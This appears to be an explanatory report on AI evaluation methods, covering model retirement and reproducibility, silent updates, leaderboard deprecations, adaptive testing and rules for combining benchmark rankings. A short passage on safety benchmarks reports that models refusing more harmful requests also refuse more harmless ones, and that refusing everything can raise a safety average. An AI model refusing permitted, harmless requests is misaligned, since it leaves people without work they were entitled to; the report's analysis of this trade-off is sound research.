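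The notice period before a model is shut down is the last chance to run it on new benchmarks, and evidence from software developers suggests that many people would miss it. Kim searched public code on GitHub for changes that replaced a retired model or service from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimates that developers made 82% of these changes after the shutdown. The share was 89% for Anthropic's models but 13% for an OpenAI programming interface that had a year's notice.

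Longer notice does not guarantee that developers will act early. OpenAI gave six months' notice for a GPT-4 preview that could read images, and 97% of the changes still came late. Kim's search terms included an error message that appears when a model no longer exists, so the sample may contain too many late changes. Only 4.5% of the developers' descriptions of their changes mentioned an evaluation or a test suite, although the weeks before a shutdown are the last chance to run the same tests on the old model and its replacement.

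### Can the anchor models still take a test?

The Epoch Capabilities Index is anchored to two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet can no longer be run. Anthropic first set its end date as 22 October 2025, while Kim lists 28 October. GPT-5 is still available in early December 2026, but only until 11 December.

The index can continue without its two anchor models because it needs only the scores they already have. Epoch AI plans to keep their values at 130 and 150 as it adds benchmarks, though it says it may revisit these calibration points. But the index loses direct evidence about the distance between the anchors, which defines the size of a point. Neither model will have a score on a benchmark from 2027, so that benchmark can be linked to the scale only through other models' scores. If someone later finds a fault in an anchor's old scores, nobody will be able to rerun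 the model to correct them unless the developer reopens access.

### How the table of scores empties

Retirement leaves gaps where old models meet new benchmarks. Current models can still take old benchmarks, but their developers often stop reporting the results, which leaves gaps in the opposite corner:

| | Older benchmarks | Newer benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Retired models | Scores exist, but nobody can repeat them | No scores, and no way to get them |
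| Current models | Few scores, because developers stop reporting them | Many scores |

Agarwal and Jain found both kinds of gap when they looked for published scores on seven general benchmarks for models that were all available in August 2026. The four leading models they surveyed (from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and Alibaba) had no scores on MMLU or MATH-500, while Indian models had scores on both. The leading models had scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, but the Indian models had none. Only MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam had scores from both groups. Anyone with access to the models could still fill these gaps, but the gaps will become permanent once the models are retired.

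With fewer shared models, a comparison between distant generations has to pass through more links. Suppose that comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2027 takes five links, each with a random error of 0.3 units of ability. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total error is 0.3 × √5, or about 0.67. But if newer models have seen part of each older test in training, and each link therefore overstates progress by 0.2, the overstatements add up to a full unit. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a full unit can raise an expected score from 50% to 73%.

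### Why it matters which scores are missing

Whether a model's score is missing depends on the model's age, its provider's retirement policy and what its developer chooses to publish. Because these gaps are not random, they can bias comparisons between models as well as make them less precise.

Missing scores do limited harm if they depend only on a model's age. A model from 2023 has no score on a 2027 benchmark, however well it would have done. An item response model can still give sound estimates if its curve is right and enough models have scores on more than one test to link the tests.

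Gaps that depend on the missing score itself are worse. Suppose a model's scores scatter around their expected values with a standard deviation of 5 points, and its developer publishes only the scores that are above expectation. For normally distributed scores, the published ones are then too high by an average of

5 × √(2/π) ≈ 4 points

If a developer publishes only a language model's favourable benchmark results, no statistical model can detect the selection from that language model's published scores alone. An independent tester can fill in the missing results while the language model can still be run, but after that only the favourable results remain.

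A missing score rarely comes with an explanation. Agarwal and Jain note that a developer may have skipped a test, run it and kept the result private, or dropped it because it no longer separates strong models. Of the 12 organizations that India's national AI program supports, ten had no published scores in the areas surveyed. Agarwal and Jain warn against treating missing scores as a sign of weak models. Missing scores can be predicted from other results, but nobody can check the prediction if the model can no longer be run.

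### Ten of fifteen models gone by August

In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) measured how quickly a study can become impossible to repeat. The original experiment, in May and June 2026, gave models the same prompt several times and asked them to list its parts, such as rules and conditions. Sarkar then ranked eight models by how similar their lists were across runs.

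On 17 August, Sarkar tried all fifteen models named in the study and found that the hosting service had withdrawn ten of them, three on 16 June and seven on 15 July. The ten included four of the eight ranked models, among them the one in second place.

The withdrawals blocked two further checks. One was whether the ranking stayed the same when Sarkar repeated the experiment with real prompts from public software projects. Only four models were tested in both experiments. Their two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.80, but a random order of four models would agree at least that well one time in six.

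The other check concerned a possible error in the test software. A DeepSeek model had failed in all 27 recorded attempts, and Sarkar had concluded that DeepSeek's models were inaccessible for this task. A later review found that the software stopped waiting after 60 seconds and logged a slow answer as a failed connection. In a new test, one of the 11 models still available took 78 seconds to answer. The time limit may therefore have caused the DeepSeek failures, but the service had withdrawn that model and it could not be retested, so Sarkar could only retract the conclusion.

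The same problem can affect any old score from a faulty setup. Berriche and colleagues corrected a setting that had cut off one model's answers, and its score rose by 85.9 points. They could find the corrected score only because the model could still be run.

Sarkar's study covers only one hosting service, so the loss of two thirds of the models in under three months is not a general rate. The eight ranked models were also open, so someone with copies of the weights and enough hardware could still run them, though perhaps not exactly as the service did. This is usually not possible with a closed model.

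### The same name for different models

A model can also change while its name stays the same. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine model developers and seven hosting companies disclose about changes after release. DeepSeek's service, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over 19 months.

Replacing a model without changing its name can create a false link between two benchmarks. In the earlier example, the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, the hard one has a difficulty of 3, and both have a slope of 1. Suppose a model with an ability of 1 gets log-odds of 1 on the easy benchmark. Its developer then replaces it, under the same name, with a model whose ability is 2, which gets log-odds of −1 on the hard benchmark. Anyone who treats the two scores as one model's will estimate a difficulty gap of 1 − (−1) = 2 instead of 3.

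Dated version names reduce the risk, and all nine developers offered dated or otherwise versioned names. But Abraham and Bucknall found that none of them lets outsiders confirm that the model they reach is the one in the developer's published evaluation. Anthropic came closest, because it named the exact version it had evaluated. The audit covers only what companies disclose, so it shows that outsiders cannot rule out silent changes but does not measure how often they happen.

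A model retired by its developer may still be available from another company. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on its own service in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. A tester could use those extra months to fill gaps in the table, though the same model may behave differently on another host. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not. Hosts may also store a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, and only one of the seven disclosed the precision for each model.

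### What happened on Chatbot Arena?

Leaderboard operators can also retire a model by no longer testing it, even if it still runs. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), which ranks models by people's votes. The researchers disclose that several of them work for Cohere, a company that enters its own models in the Arena.

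By spring 2025, 205 of the Arena's 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in votes, but its public code listed only 47 models as deprecated. Singh and colleagues describe all 205 as silently deprecated. However, some of the 205 must be on the public list, because 205 and 47 add up to more than 243. If all 47 listed models are among the 205, the Arena dropped 158 without notice.

The Arena had dropped 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones. Under its policy, it could retire a model after 3,000 votes if the model's series had two newer models "and/or" if more than three providers offered better models at the same price or less. Singh and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot check a rule worded this way, and they found that some dropped models did not meet its conditions.

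### Why dropped models can distort a ranking from votes

On a benchmark with fixed items, a retired model's score has no effect on the scores of other models. In a ranking from votes it does, because a win counts for more against a strong opponent than against a weak one. The Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a positive strength π and sets the chance that model i beats model j at

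P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

This is equivalent to the item response curve, with the logarithm of πᵢ as ability and the logarithm of the opponent's strength as difficulty. Models that have never been matched directly can still get comparable ratings through shared opponents, but only if enough votes connect them and the contest conditions stay the same.

Prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% of the total on the Arena in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and the share of mathematics and coding prompts also rose. A model that left the Arena early has ratings based on the older mix of prompts.

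Singh and colleagues simulated the removal of a model from a ranking, using four models, A to D, and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% of the time on the second. The first 1,000 votes came mostly from the first kind of task, and the next 1,000 shifted towards the second. Removing D after the first 1,000 votes put B and C higher in the ranking, and A and D lower, than keeping all four models throughout.

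If models B and D were compared equally often on both kinds of task, B would win 55% of the votes. If D is withdrawn before the second kind becomes common, B's win rate against D stays close to 90%. This overstates B's lead over D and raises B's rating relative to the models that remain.

The simulation shows that removing models can change a ranking, but it doesn't measure how much removals changed the Arena's ranking. Singh and colleagues chose the win rates, and a swing from 90% to 20% is extreme. They also treat the ranking without removals as the true one, although it averages older and newer prompts. A ranking based only on recent votes might be more useful to someone choosing a model today.

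A second simulation used 2,000 votes to rank seven models with known strengths. The ranking was correct when any two models could be paired, but it put the four weakest in the wrong order when only certain pairs were allowed. The same problem could affect the Arena, but Singh and colleagues do not show that its votes have split into separate groups of models. A complete split seems unlikely, because old votes stay in the data and each new model is compared with the models that are active when it arrives. The more likely problem is that some groups are linked by only a few votes.

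In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised to explain more clearly how it retires models and to mark retired ones. Its factual objections concern other parts of the criticism, such as private testing before release, and do not dispute the number of dropped models. One objection was that open models made up 40.9% of the Arena's activity, not 8.8%. In the version of the paper that separates open-weight from fully open-source models, the two groups together have 38.6% of the data, so the two sides now nearly agree on that point.

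LMArena also said that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. This is a reasonable aim for a public website, but it leaves fewer new votes for the older and weaker models that link other models' ratings on a common scale.

Singh and colleagues recommend publishing a full list of retired models and removing the lowest 30% within each of the proprietary, open-weight and open-source groups. Removing equal shares would treat the groups more fairly, but it would still remove the weakest models first, so the votes that connect the bottom of the scale to newer models would continue to become fewer.

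### What can replace a retired model?

The remedies differ mainly in whether they allow new tests or only preserve old ones:

| Remedy | New benchmark for an old model? | Check of an old score? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen scores with version labels | No | No |
| Saved answers to each item | No | The scoring, but not the run |
| Open-weight models as anchors | Yes | Yes, if the setup is known |
| Access for researchers | Yes, while it lasts | Yes, if the setup is known |
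| Weights in the developer's storage | Only if the developer runs them | Only if the developer runs them |

A retired model's score can still be compared with those of new models if the test does not change. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) uses this approach for a benchmark of grammar and translation in 30 languages. It labels each version of the benchmark's hardest subset of items and of the group of language models that grades the translations, so that readers know which scores can be compared.

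Errors in a retired model's scores, including those due to chance, cannot be corrected by running the model again. On the grammar test, a model's best and worst of three runs in the same language differed by a median of 22 points in accuracy at the usual settings. Burkert and colleagues therefore use a more stable setting for their main score, but a retired model that has only a single noisy run is left with that result. They also keep the test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this prevents outsiders from repeating a score even for models that still run. The models that grade the translations will also be retired, and new graders could grade the old translations again only if someone had saved those translations.

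If testers keep every answer, not only the total score, others can later correct an answer key, repair the program that reads the answers or fit an item response model. Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, so much of the analysis could be repeated after the models were no longer available. The review found, for example, that one tolerance in the analysis was absolute although it was described as relative. With a relative tolerance, results settled early in 80 of 98 cases instead of 50.

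Saved answers also allow comparisons with future models on the same questions. A language model acting as judge could compare a new model's solution with one that GPT-4 wrote in 2023. But once a model can no longer be run, researchers cannot test it on questions it was never asked or redo a run in which the software cut it off.

Researchers can run an open-weight model on every new benchmark, and its training data cannot include the answers to a test written after its training ended. Llama 3 405B matched the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on WeirdML, so it could replace that model as a link between old and new benchmarks at that level of ability, at least for similar tasks.

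One anchor model is not enough to link an older test to a newer one. If a model scores 73% on the older test and 27% on the newer one, with 100 questions in each and slopes known to be equal, the standard error of the estimated difficulty gap is about 0.32. With ten such models, it falls to 0.10. The anchors should also span a wide range of abilities and come from several developers, or the scale may reflect the strengths of one model family.

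The largest open models need expensive hardware, and testers who rent them from a host depend on that host's schedule and settings. Testers can reduce this dependence somewhat by recording a content hash, a fingerprint that changes if the files change. Abraham and Bucknall found one host, Replicate, that identifies each version this way and keeps old versions available. The hash confirms which files were used, but testers still have to record the prompt and other settings.

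Researchers may still be able to use some retired models, but they need the company's consent. OpenAI may let some customers pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, by arrangement with its sales team, and Anthropic offers one retired model on request. Contracts can be another obstacle. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's audit had terms that restrict or could restrict benchmarking. Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly, while the other five forbid certain competitive uses in language broad enough to include it. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith benchmarking in research and audits. This would remove the contractual risk, but it would not oblige a company to keep a model running.

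In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. One reason it gives is the loss to research when models are retired, especially research that compares past models with modern ones. Keeping the weights prevents a permanent loss, but nobody can run a benchmark on a model while it is in storage. Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point but has set no date.

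Anthropic cites cost as an obstacle to keeping old models available. It says the cost and complexity of offering models to the public grow roughly in proportion to their number, so serving twenty old models would cost about twenty times as much as serving one. But a benchmark needs a model only for the length of a run, and loading each retired model for a few days a year would probably cost much less than continuous public access. Anthropic's commitments do not include such a schedule.

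Claude Opus 3, also known as Claude 3 Opus, is the exception so far. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chatbot, and to developers on request. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it intends to grant these requests liberally. Evaluators can therefore use Opus 3 to link the tests of 2024 to those of 2027. But Anthropic chose it for its character and its popularity with users, not for its place on a scale of ability, and has not committed to doing the same for other models. It has made no such arrangement for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on which the Epoch Capabilities Index depends.

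For closed models, the cheapest safeguard is to test them before they are shut down. A tester could run each deprecated model several times on the newest benchmarks and save every answer along with the exact model version and settings. The newest benchmarks should take priority because testing later models cannot replace the old model's scores on them. Anthropic's notice period leaves about two months for this testing.

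## Which benchmarks should be used, and how should their rankings be combined?

A benchmark's tasks should resemble the work the chosen model will do, and most of the compared models should score in the middle of its scale, where scores are most informative. Someone choosing a programming model from the five on Anthropic's page could start with FrontierCode, where their scores range from 32 to 49%.

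Combining several benchmarks is hard because no rule for it is neutral. Two reasonable rules can produce different winners from the same scores, and under some rules the winner also depends on which other models are ranked.

### Fitting a benchmark to a decision

An average over many benchmarks can be a poor guide to a particular decision. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) compares a ranking of more than 4,300 models, based on their results on 21,065 questions from five benchmarks including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, with rankings by helpfulness and honesty. The helpfulness and honesty rankings came from reward models, programs trained on ratings of answers, which scored the language models' responses to a separate set of instructions.

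Among models with at least 70 billion parameters, the plain average agreed with one helpfulness ranking on 54% of pairs and with another on 48%. A random order would agree on 50%. The researchers then learned a weight for each question from smaller models whose order they knew, which raised agreement on the large models to 78% and 62%. The best-matching single task reached 68% and 62%.

Learning the weights took about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions, far more than most buyers have, and the preferences came from programs, not from people using the models. The result is therefore stronger evidence against relying on a general average than for using learned weights. A buyer is probably better off with one or two benchmarks close to the intended work and a trial on some real tasks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that even a few results for a new model improved predictions of its other scores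 more than additional data on older models did.

### How adaptive testing works

No fixed set of items suits every model. Computerized adaptive testing, which educational testers have used for decades, chooses items for each test-taker during the test. It needs a bank of items whose difficulty and discrimination are already known from other models' results. The test then repeats three steps:

1. Pick the unused item that gives the most information at the current estimate of the model's ability.
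2. Record whether the model solves it.
3. Estimate the ability again from all the answers so far.

The test stops after a set number of items or when the standard error is small enough.

In the earlier example, the benchmark's items all have a discrimination of 2 and are spread evenly over difficulties of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. A model with an ability of 3 is almost certain to solve any item in the three easiest groups, so 60 of every 100 items provide almost no information about its ability. An adaptive test would soon give it only items with difficulties of 2 and 4. About 40 of these would measure its ability as precisely as 100 items from the whole benchmark.

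An adaptive test gives stronger models harder items, so strong and weak models all solve roughly half of their items. The models therefore have to be ranked by their estimated abilities rather than by their percentage of right answers.

### Fluid Benchmarking

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues applied this method to models in training. They used the results of 102 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of the items in six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. They then tested six other models, with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters, at 61 to 94 points during each model's training.

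The table compares adaptive tests with random items, which were scored both as percentages and as ability estimates. Rank error is the average number of places between a model's ranks on two benchmarks that test the same capability, such as MMLU and ARC. Fluctuation is how much scores jump up and down during training, relative to the total gain. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 100 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Fluctuation, 100 items |
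|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, percentage | 20.0 | 16.9 | 29.0 | 19.8 |
| Random items, ability estimate | 14.1 | 10.6 | 18.2 | 17.8 |
| Adaptive items, ability estimate | 10.1 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 6.1 |

With 100 items, most of the reduction in rank error came from estimating ability instead of counting right answers, and most of the reduction in fluctuation came from choosing items adaptively. With 500 items, the three methods had nearly the same rank error (9.1, 8.4 and 8.3 places), but the adaptive test still fluctuated half as much as the percentage score.

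Madaan and colleagues found that 100 items selected with item response theory give noisier scores than a full benchmark. Hofmann and colleagues found that scores from such a fixed selection also fluctuated more than scores from 100 random items (30.5 against 19.8). Scores from the adaptive test, which also uses item response theory, fluctuated far less, so much of the problem seems to come from giving every model the same few items.

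Adaptive tests also avoided most mislabeled MMLU questions, because these tend to have low discrimination. About one in a hundred adaptive tests of 100 questions contained a mislabeled question, while random tests of that length contained 0.75 mislabeled questions on average.

Adaptive testing suits models in training especially well because they start with nearly random answers and end up competent, so they need different items at each stage. In one run, the number of items needed for a set precision varied from about 20 to more than 80. Finished models of similar strength need mostly the same items, so a fixed set chosen for their level would probably work almost as well as adaptive testing.

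### Short tests of safety

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tried adaptive testing on their eight safety benchmarks, which have 5,255 items in total. On a safety benchmark, a model's ability is its tendency to respond in the way the benchmark rewards, for example by refusing to help with a crime. On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptive items, or 1 to 3% of each benchmark, gave rankings with a Spearman correlation of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full ranking. The errors in the estimated scores were 18 to 34% smaller than with ten random items.

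This advantage shrank quickly as the tests got longer. With 50 items, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive testing is therefore most useful when a test has to be very short, for instance when a developer wants to run it on many versions of a model during training.

A high correlation with the full ranking is also less impressive when the models differ widely, because even random items then rank them well. The researchers' fixed 25-item test for what they call refusal strictness produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.94 with the full results, compared with 0.90 for random sets of the same size. The fixed test's advantage was larger for truthfulness, at 0.83 compared with 0.67.

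*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports similar savings on six safety benchmarks, checked on ten held-out models at a time. Wherever a Spearman correlation above 0.90 was attainable, adaptive testing reached it with at least 80% fewer items. On AIR-Bench 2024, it needed only about six of the 5,694 items, a 99.9% reduction.

They also found that ability estimates spread out models with nearly perfect scores. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of this spread arises because the ability scale stretches differences near 100%. The test has 1,000 items, so a model scoring 95.7% gave 43 unsafe answers and one scoring 99.9% gave only one, a clear difference. Scores of 99.8% and 99.9% would differ by a single answer, which is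 too small a difference to be reliable on any scale.

### When the item estimates come from older models

An adaptive test relies on item estimates from models that are usually older than the one it measures. If none of the older models solved an item, their results show only that it is hard. Hofmann and colleagues point out that such items all get effectively the same maximum difficulty. A stronger new model quickly reaches these items, and the test then cannot tell which of them are harder. They therefore recommend regularly updating the estimates with new results.

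The estimates can also be wrong for a new generation of models. *CurveShift* (2026) describes a check for one such error, in which newer models do better on hard items than their overall ability predicts. It adds a term δ to the simplest item response model:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty + δ

The term applies only to newer models on hard items. If δ is zero, the old difficulties still hold.

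Suppose δ is 1 and a new model has an ability of 3. It would solve 73% of the hard items with a difficulty of 3 instead of 50%, and an adaptive test of such items would estimate its ability as 4. If these items made up a tenth of a full benchmark, the model's percentage score would rise by only about two points. An adaptive test is more exposed to this error because it concentrates on a few items of similar difficulty.

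Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that future models will need their own calibration. A partial safeguard would be to run some new models on the full benchmark and check whether the adaptive test gives them the same abilities. The same check is needed when the language changes. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, item estimates transferred worst to and from Swahili.

### The rule can decide the winner

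Suppose model A scores 99% on an easy benchmark and 30% on a hard one, and model B scores 92% and 38%. The winner depends on how the scores are averaged:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Mean percentage | Mean log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 30% | 64.5 | 1.87 |
| B | 92% | 38% | 65.0 | 0.98 |

B has the higher mean percentage because its lead on the hard benchmark (8 points) is larger than A's lead on the easy one (7 points). In log-odds, A's lead on the easy benchmark is 2.15 and B's lead on the hard one is 0.36, so A ranks first. Counting benchmark wins gives a tie.

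The mean percentage is the share of tasks a model would complete if half of them came from each benchmark, so it suits a user who wants as many tasks done as possible. Log-odds give more weight to B making eight times as many mistakes as A on easy tasks, which matters to someone who will not check the answers. The weights can also change the ranking, since A wins on percentages too if the easy benchmark counts for more than 53% of the total.

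With 100 questions per benchmark, either lead could be due to chance. The 0.5-point gap in mean percentage has a standard error of about 3.6 points, and the 0.90 gap in mean log-odds has a standard error of about 0.56. One more mistake by A on the easy benchmark would lower its mean log-odds from 1.87 to 1.52. The Epoch Capabilities Index fits a curve for each benchmark instead of averaging scores, but this is also a choice about how to combine results.

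Some benchmarks should not be averaged. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench also tend to refuse more harmless ones on OR-Bench-Hard. The correlations between ability on OR-Bench-Hard and ability on the other two were between −0.67 and −0.77. An average of all three hides this trade-off. It also counts refusals of harmful requests twice, because HarmBench and SORRY-Bench measure nearly the same thing (their correlation is 0.89), so a model could raise its average by refusing more requests of every kind, harmful or harmless.

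### The other models can decide the winner

Many leaderboards avoid averaging scores and use the mean win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins across all the benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks rank four models in the order A, B, C, D, and a third ranks them B, C, D, A. Each model has three opponents on three benchmarks, which makes nine comparisons:

| Models in the ranking | A | B | C | D |
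|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 6/9 | 7/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 |
| A and B only | 2/3 | 1/3 | | |

B leads when all four models are ranked, but A leads when C and D are removed, even though the order of A and B on each benchmark stays the same. The third benchmark ranks C and D between B and A, so A loses three comparisons there when all four models are included and only one when C and D are removed.

This also happens with real models. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, ranked models on each of MMLU's 57 subjects by the accuracy, speed and brevity of their answers, then averaged the three ranks, which gives the same order as the mean win rate. In world history, adding a Llama 2 model to 15 others moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. The researchers found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

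### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, applied the theorem to benchmarks, with the tasks as voters and the models as candidates. With at least three models and three tasks, no rule that uses only the rankings on each task can meet all of these conditions:

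- It gives a consistent ranking for every possible combination of task rankings.
- If every task ranks X above Y, the combined ranking does too.
- No single task decides the order of every pair regardless of the others.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the tasks order X and Y.

The mean win rate violates the last condition, as the example with C and D shows. Majority voting satisfies it. Under this rule, X beats Y if more benchmarks rank X higher, so A beats B by two to one whether or not C and D are included. But majority results can form a cycle. On formal logic, Gordienko and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and shortness, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and shortness. No ranking of the three models agrees with all of these majorities.

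The theorem does not apply to averages of percentages, because they use the scores and not just the ranks. Adding a model never changes the order of the others. But the user has to accept that a point on one benchmark is worth as much as a point on any other.

### Diversity against stability

Zhang and Hardt also measured how easily changes that should not matter can alter a combined ranking. For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, they ranked the top fifth of the models, then searched for the set of weaker models that would change that ranking most when added. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they simulated replacing some answers in the key with random ones, and searched for the combination of replacements that would have the largest effect. Replacing answers this way shrinks the gaps between models on a task without changing their expected order, so it works like giving the task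 less weight.

The more the tasks disagreed, the more the ranking could change. The correlation between disagreement and the share of model pairs whose order reversed was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks that mostly agree, the worst combination found reversed 12% of pairs. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose tasks disagree much more, the worst combination found reversed 54%.

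If all the tasks rank the models identically, changing the weights cannot alter the order, so some connection between varied tasks and unstable rankings is unavoidable. The percentages describe the worst case found by a deliberate search, and ordinary changes to a leaderboard would usually change the ranking less. For the Open LLM Leaderboard, Zhang and Hardt also used only the top 100 of thousands of models, and tasks tend to disagree more about models of similar strength. Still, a varied set of tasks covers more skills but makes the overall ranking less stable, which is a good reason to publish the separate results next to the total.

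Gordienko and colleagues looked for cases in which the conflict disappears. In one case, the models can be placed on a line, for example from small to large, and each measure ranks models lower the further they are from its single best point on either side. With an odd number of such measures, majority voting gives a consistent ranking and meets Arrow's other conditions.

In their MMLU data, majorities gave a consistent ranking in 94% of almost 200,000 combinations of subjects, models and measures, compared with 67% for random rankings. The share was 100% with three accuracy measures, but 81% with one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures. The overall figure is high partly because the four available accuracy measures were similar, differing only in how strictly they treated answer format. Most combinations also included no more than five models, and larger sets of models were less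 likely to meet conditions such as the one about the line.

If majority comparisons form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one model still beats every other. If none does, they shortlist the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. On 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine learning tasks, majority comparisons gave a full ranking for 40 and a clear winner for another 21. For 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist excluded at least one model.

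Other researchers have applied voting theory to related problems. *Metritocracy* (2025) uses it to choose a smaller set of benchmarks that still represents the full one. If a large enough group of benchmarks rank a model near the top, the smaller set has to reflect this. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats training on a benchmark's data as manipulation of the combined ranking. It assumes a rule under which a higher place on one benchmark never lowers a model's overall place, so a developer can't hurt a model's overall place by raising its place on one test through training.

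### Should hard questions count for more?

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RankLLM*, propose a ranking in which hard questions earn more credit. They applied it to 35,550 questions from six benchmarks and 30 models (26 by the description of the setup). The method calculates a score for each model and a difficulty for each question, and each depends on the other:

model's score ∝ sum over solved questions of (difficulty / number of models that solved the question)

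question's difficulty ∝ sum over models that failed it of (model's score / number of questions the model failed)

A program repeats the two calculations until the numbers stop changing. If only two models solve a question, each gets half of the question's difficulty as credit, and if 20 models solve it, each gets a twentieth.

RankLLM's ranking has a Kendall's tau of 0.85 with the ranking by plain accuracy, so the two rankings order about 7.5% of model pairs differently. One such pair is Qwen2-0.5B, which answered 20.2% of the questions correctly, and DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, which answered 30.5%. RankLLM ranks the Qwen model higher because it solved 5.5% of the hard questions and the DeepSeek model only 2.4%.

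To test the method, the researchers asked 20 people which question was harder in each of 70 pairs. The estimated difficulties agreed with the majority on 90% of pairs, compared with 63% for a simple count of the models that failed. This supports the difficulty estimates, but it does not show that hard questions should count for more when ranking models. A simulation with five invented models doesn't show this either, because the researchers assumed it when they set up the simulation. Two of the models each solved 85 of 100 questions, and the researchers defined the one that solved more hard questions as the better model.

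Item response theory gives a reason for doubt. Suppose an easy question has a difficulty of 0, a hard one has a difficulty of 2, and both have a discrimination of 1. The chance of solving only the hard one, divided by the chance of solving only the easy one, is

exp(ability − 2) / exp(ability − 0) = exp(−2) ≈ 0.14

Ability cancels out, so the ratio is the same for weak and strong models. Solving only the hard question is therefore no better evidence of ability than solving only the easy one. When all questions separate strong models from weak ones equally well and all models are given the same questions, only the number of right answers matters. Questions that separate models better deserve more weight, but hard questions do not always do this.

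Giving hard questions extra weight can also reward luck and errors. A weak model's few right answers to hard multiple-choice questions may be guesses. A question with a wrong answer key can look very hard, and RankLLM then gives extra credit to the models that match the wrong key.

The choice also depends on how the model will be used. For everyday work, a model that solves 30% of all questions is probably more useful than one that solves 20%. A research group that needs help with its hardest problems may reasonably care more about the 5.5%, but it could use a harder benchmark instead, which would give the same emphasis and let readers see which questions the ranking depends on.

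### What should a report of a ranking state?

Readers should be able to repeat a ranking, or at least work out why another one differs. To do this, they need the exact version of each model and benchmark, the date of the test and the setup, including the prompt, tools, scaffold, reasoning budget and scoring method. Even small differences in scoring can affect results. Takayama and Shimizu compared results for the same 22 models from two leaderboards, one that recorded answers as right or wrong and one that recorded the probability each model gave to the correct option. The right-or-wrong results tended to give higher ability estimates.

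Each score needs an interval and a note on which sources of error the interval covers. Takayama and Shimizu point out that their standard errors for these 22 models treat the item estimates as exact, and so leave out the error in those estimates. An adaptive test that treats its item estimates as fixed leaves out the same error.

Models whose scores are not reliably different should share a rank. Suppose three models score 62%, 60% and 51% on 500 independent questions. The standard error of the difference between any two is about 3.1 points, so the first two are effectively tied and the third is clearly behind. A table could list their ranks as 1–2, 1–2 and 3. Resampling the questions gives a more precise comparison because it accounts for all the models having answered the same ones.

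Resampling also shows how much of a combined ranking is reliable. When Gordienko and colleagues resampled MMLU questions, the original winner beat every other model in 87% of the samples on average, but the full order stayed the same in only 76%. A report can give both figures for its own ranking.

Anyone who publishes a combined ranking should state the combining rule, the weights and all the models included, and say whether another common rule would change the winner. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues advise evaluators to justify their weights, report abilities separately where benchmarks measure different things, and check whether a new benchmark adds anything to the existing ones.

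If the report claims that two benchmarks agree, it should give Kendall's tau for several ranges of rank, each with at least ten models where possible, as BenchBench recommends. For example, tau might be 0.78 across all 60 models but 0.33 among the top ten. A reader choosing between two of the top ten would then know to look at their scores on each benchmark.
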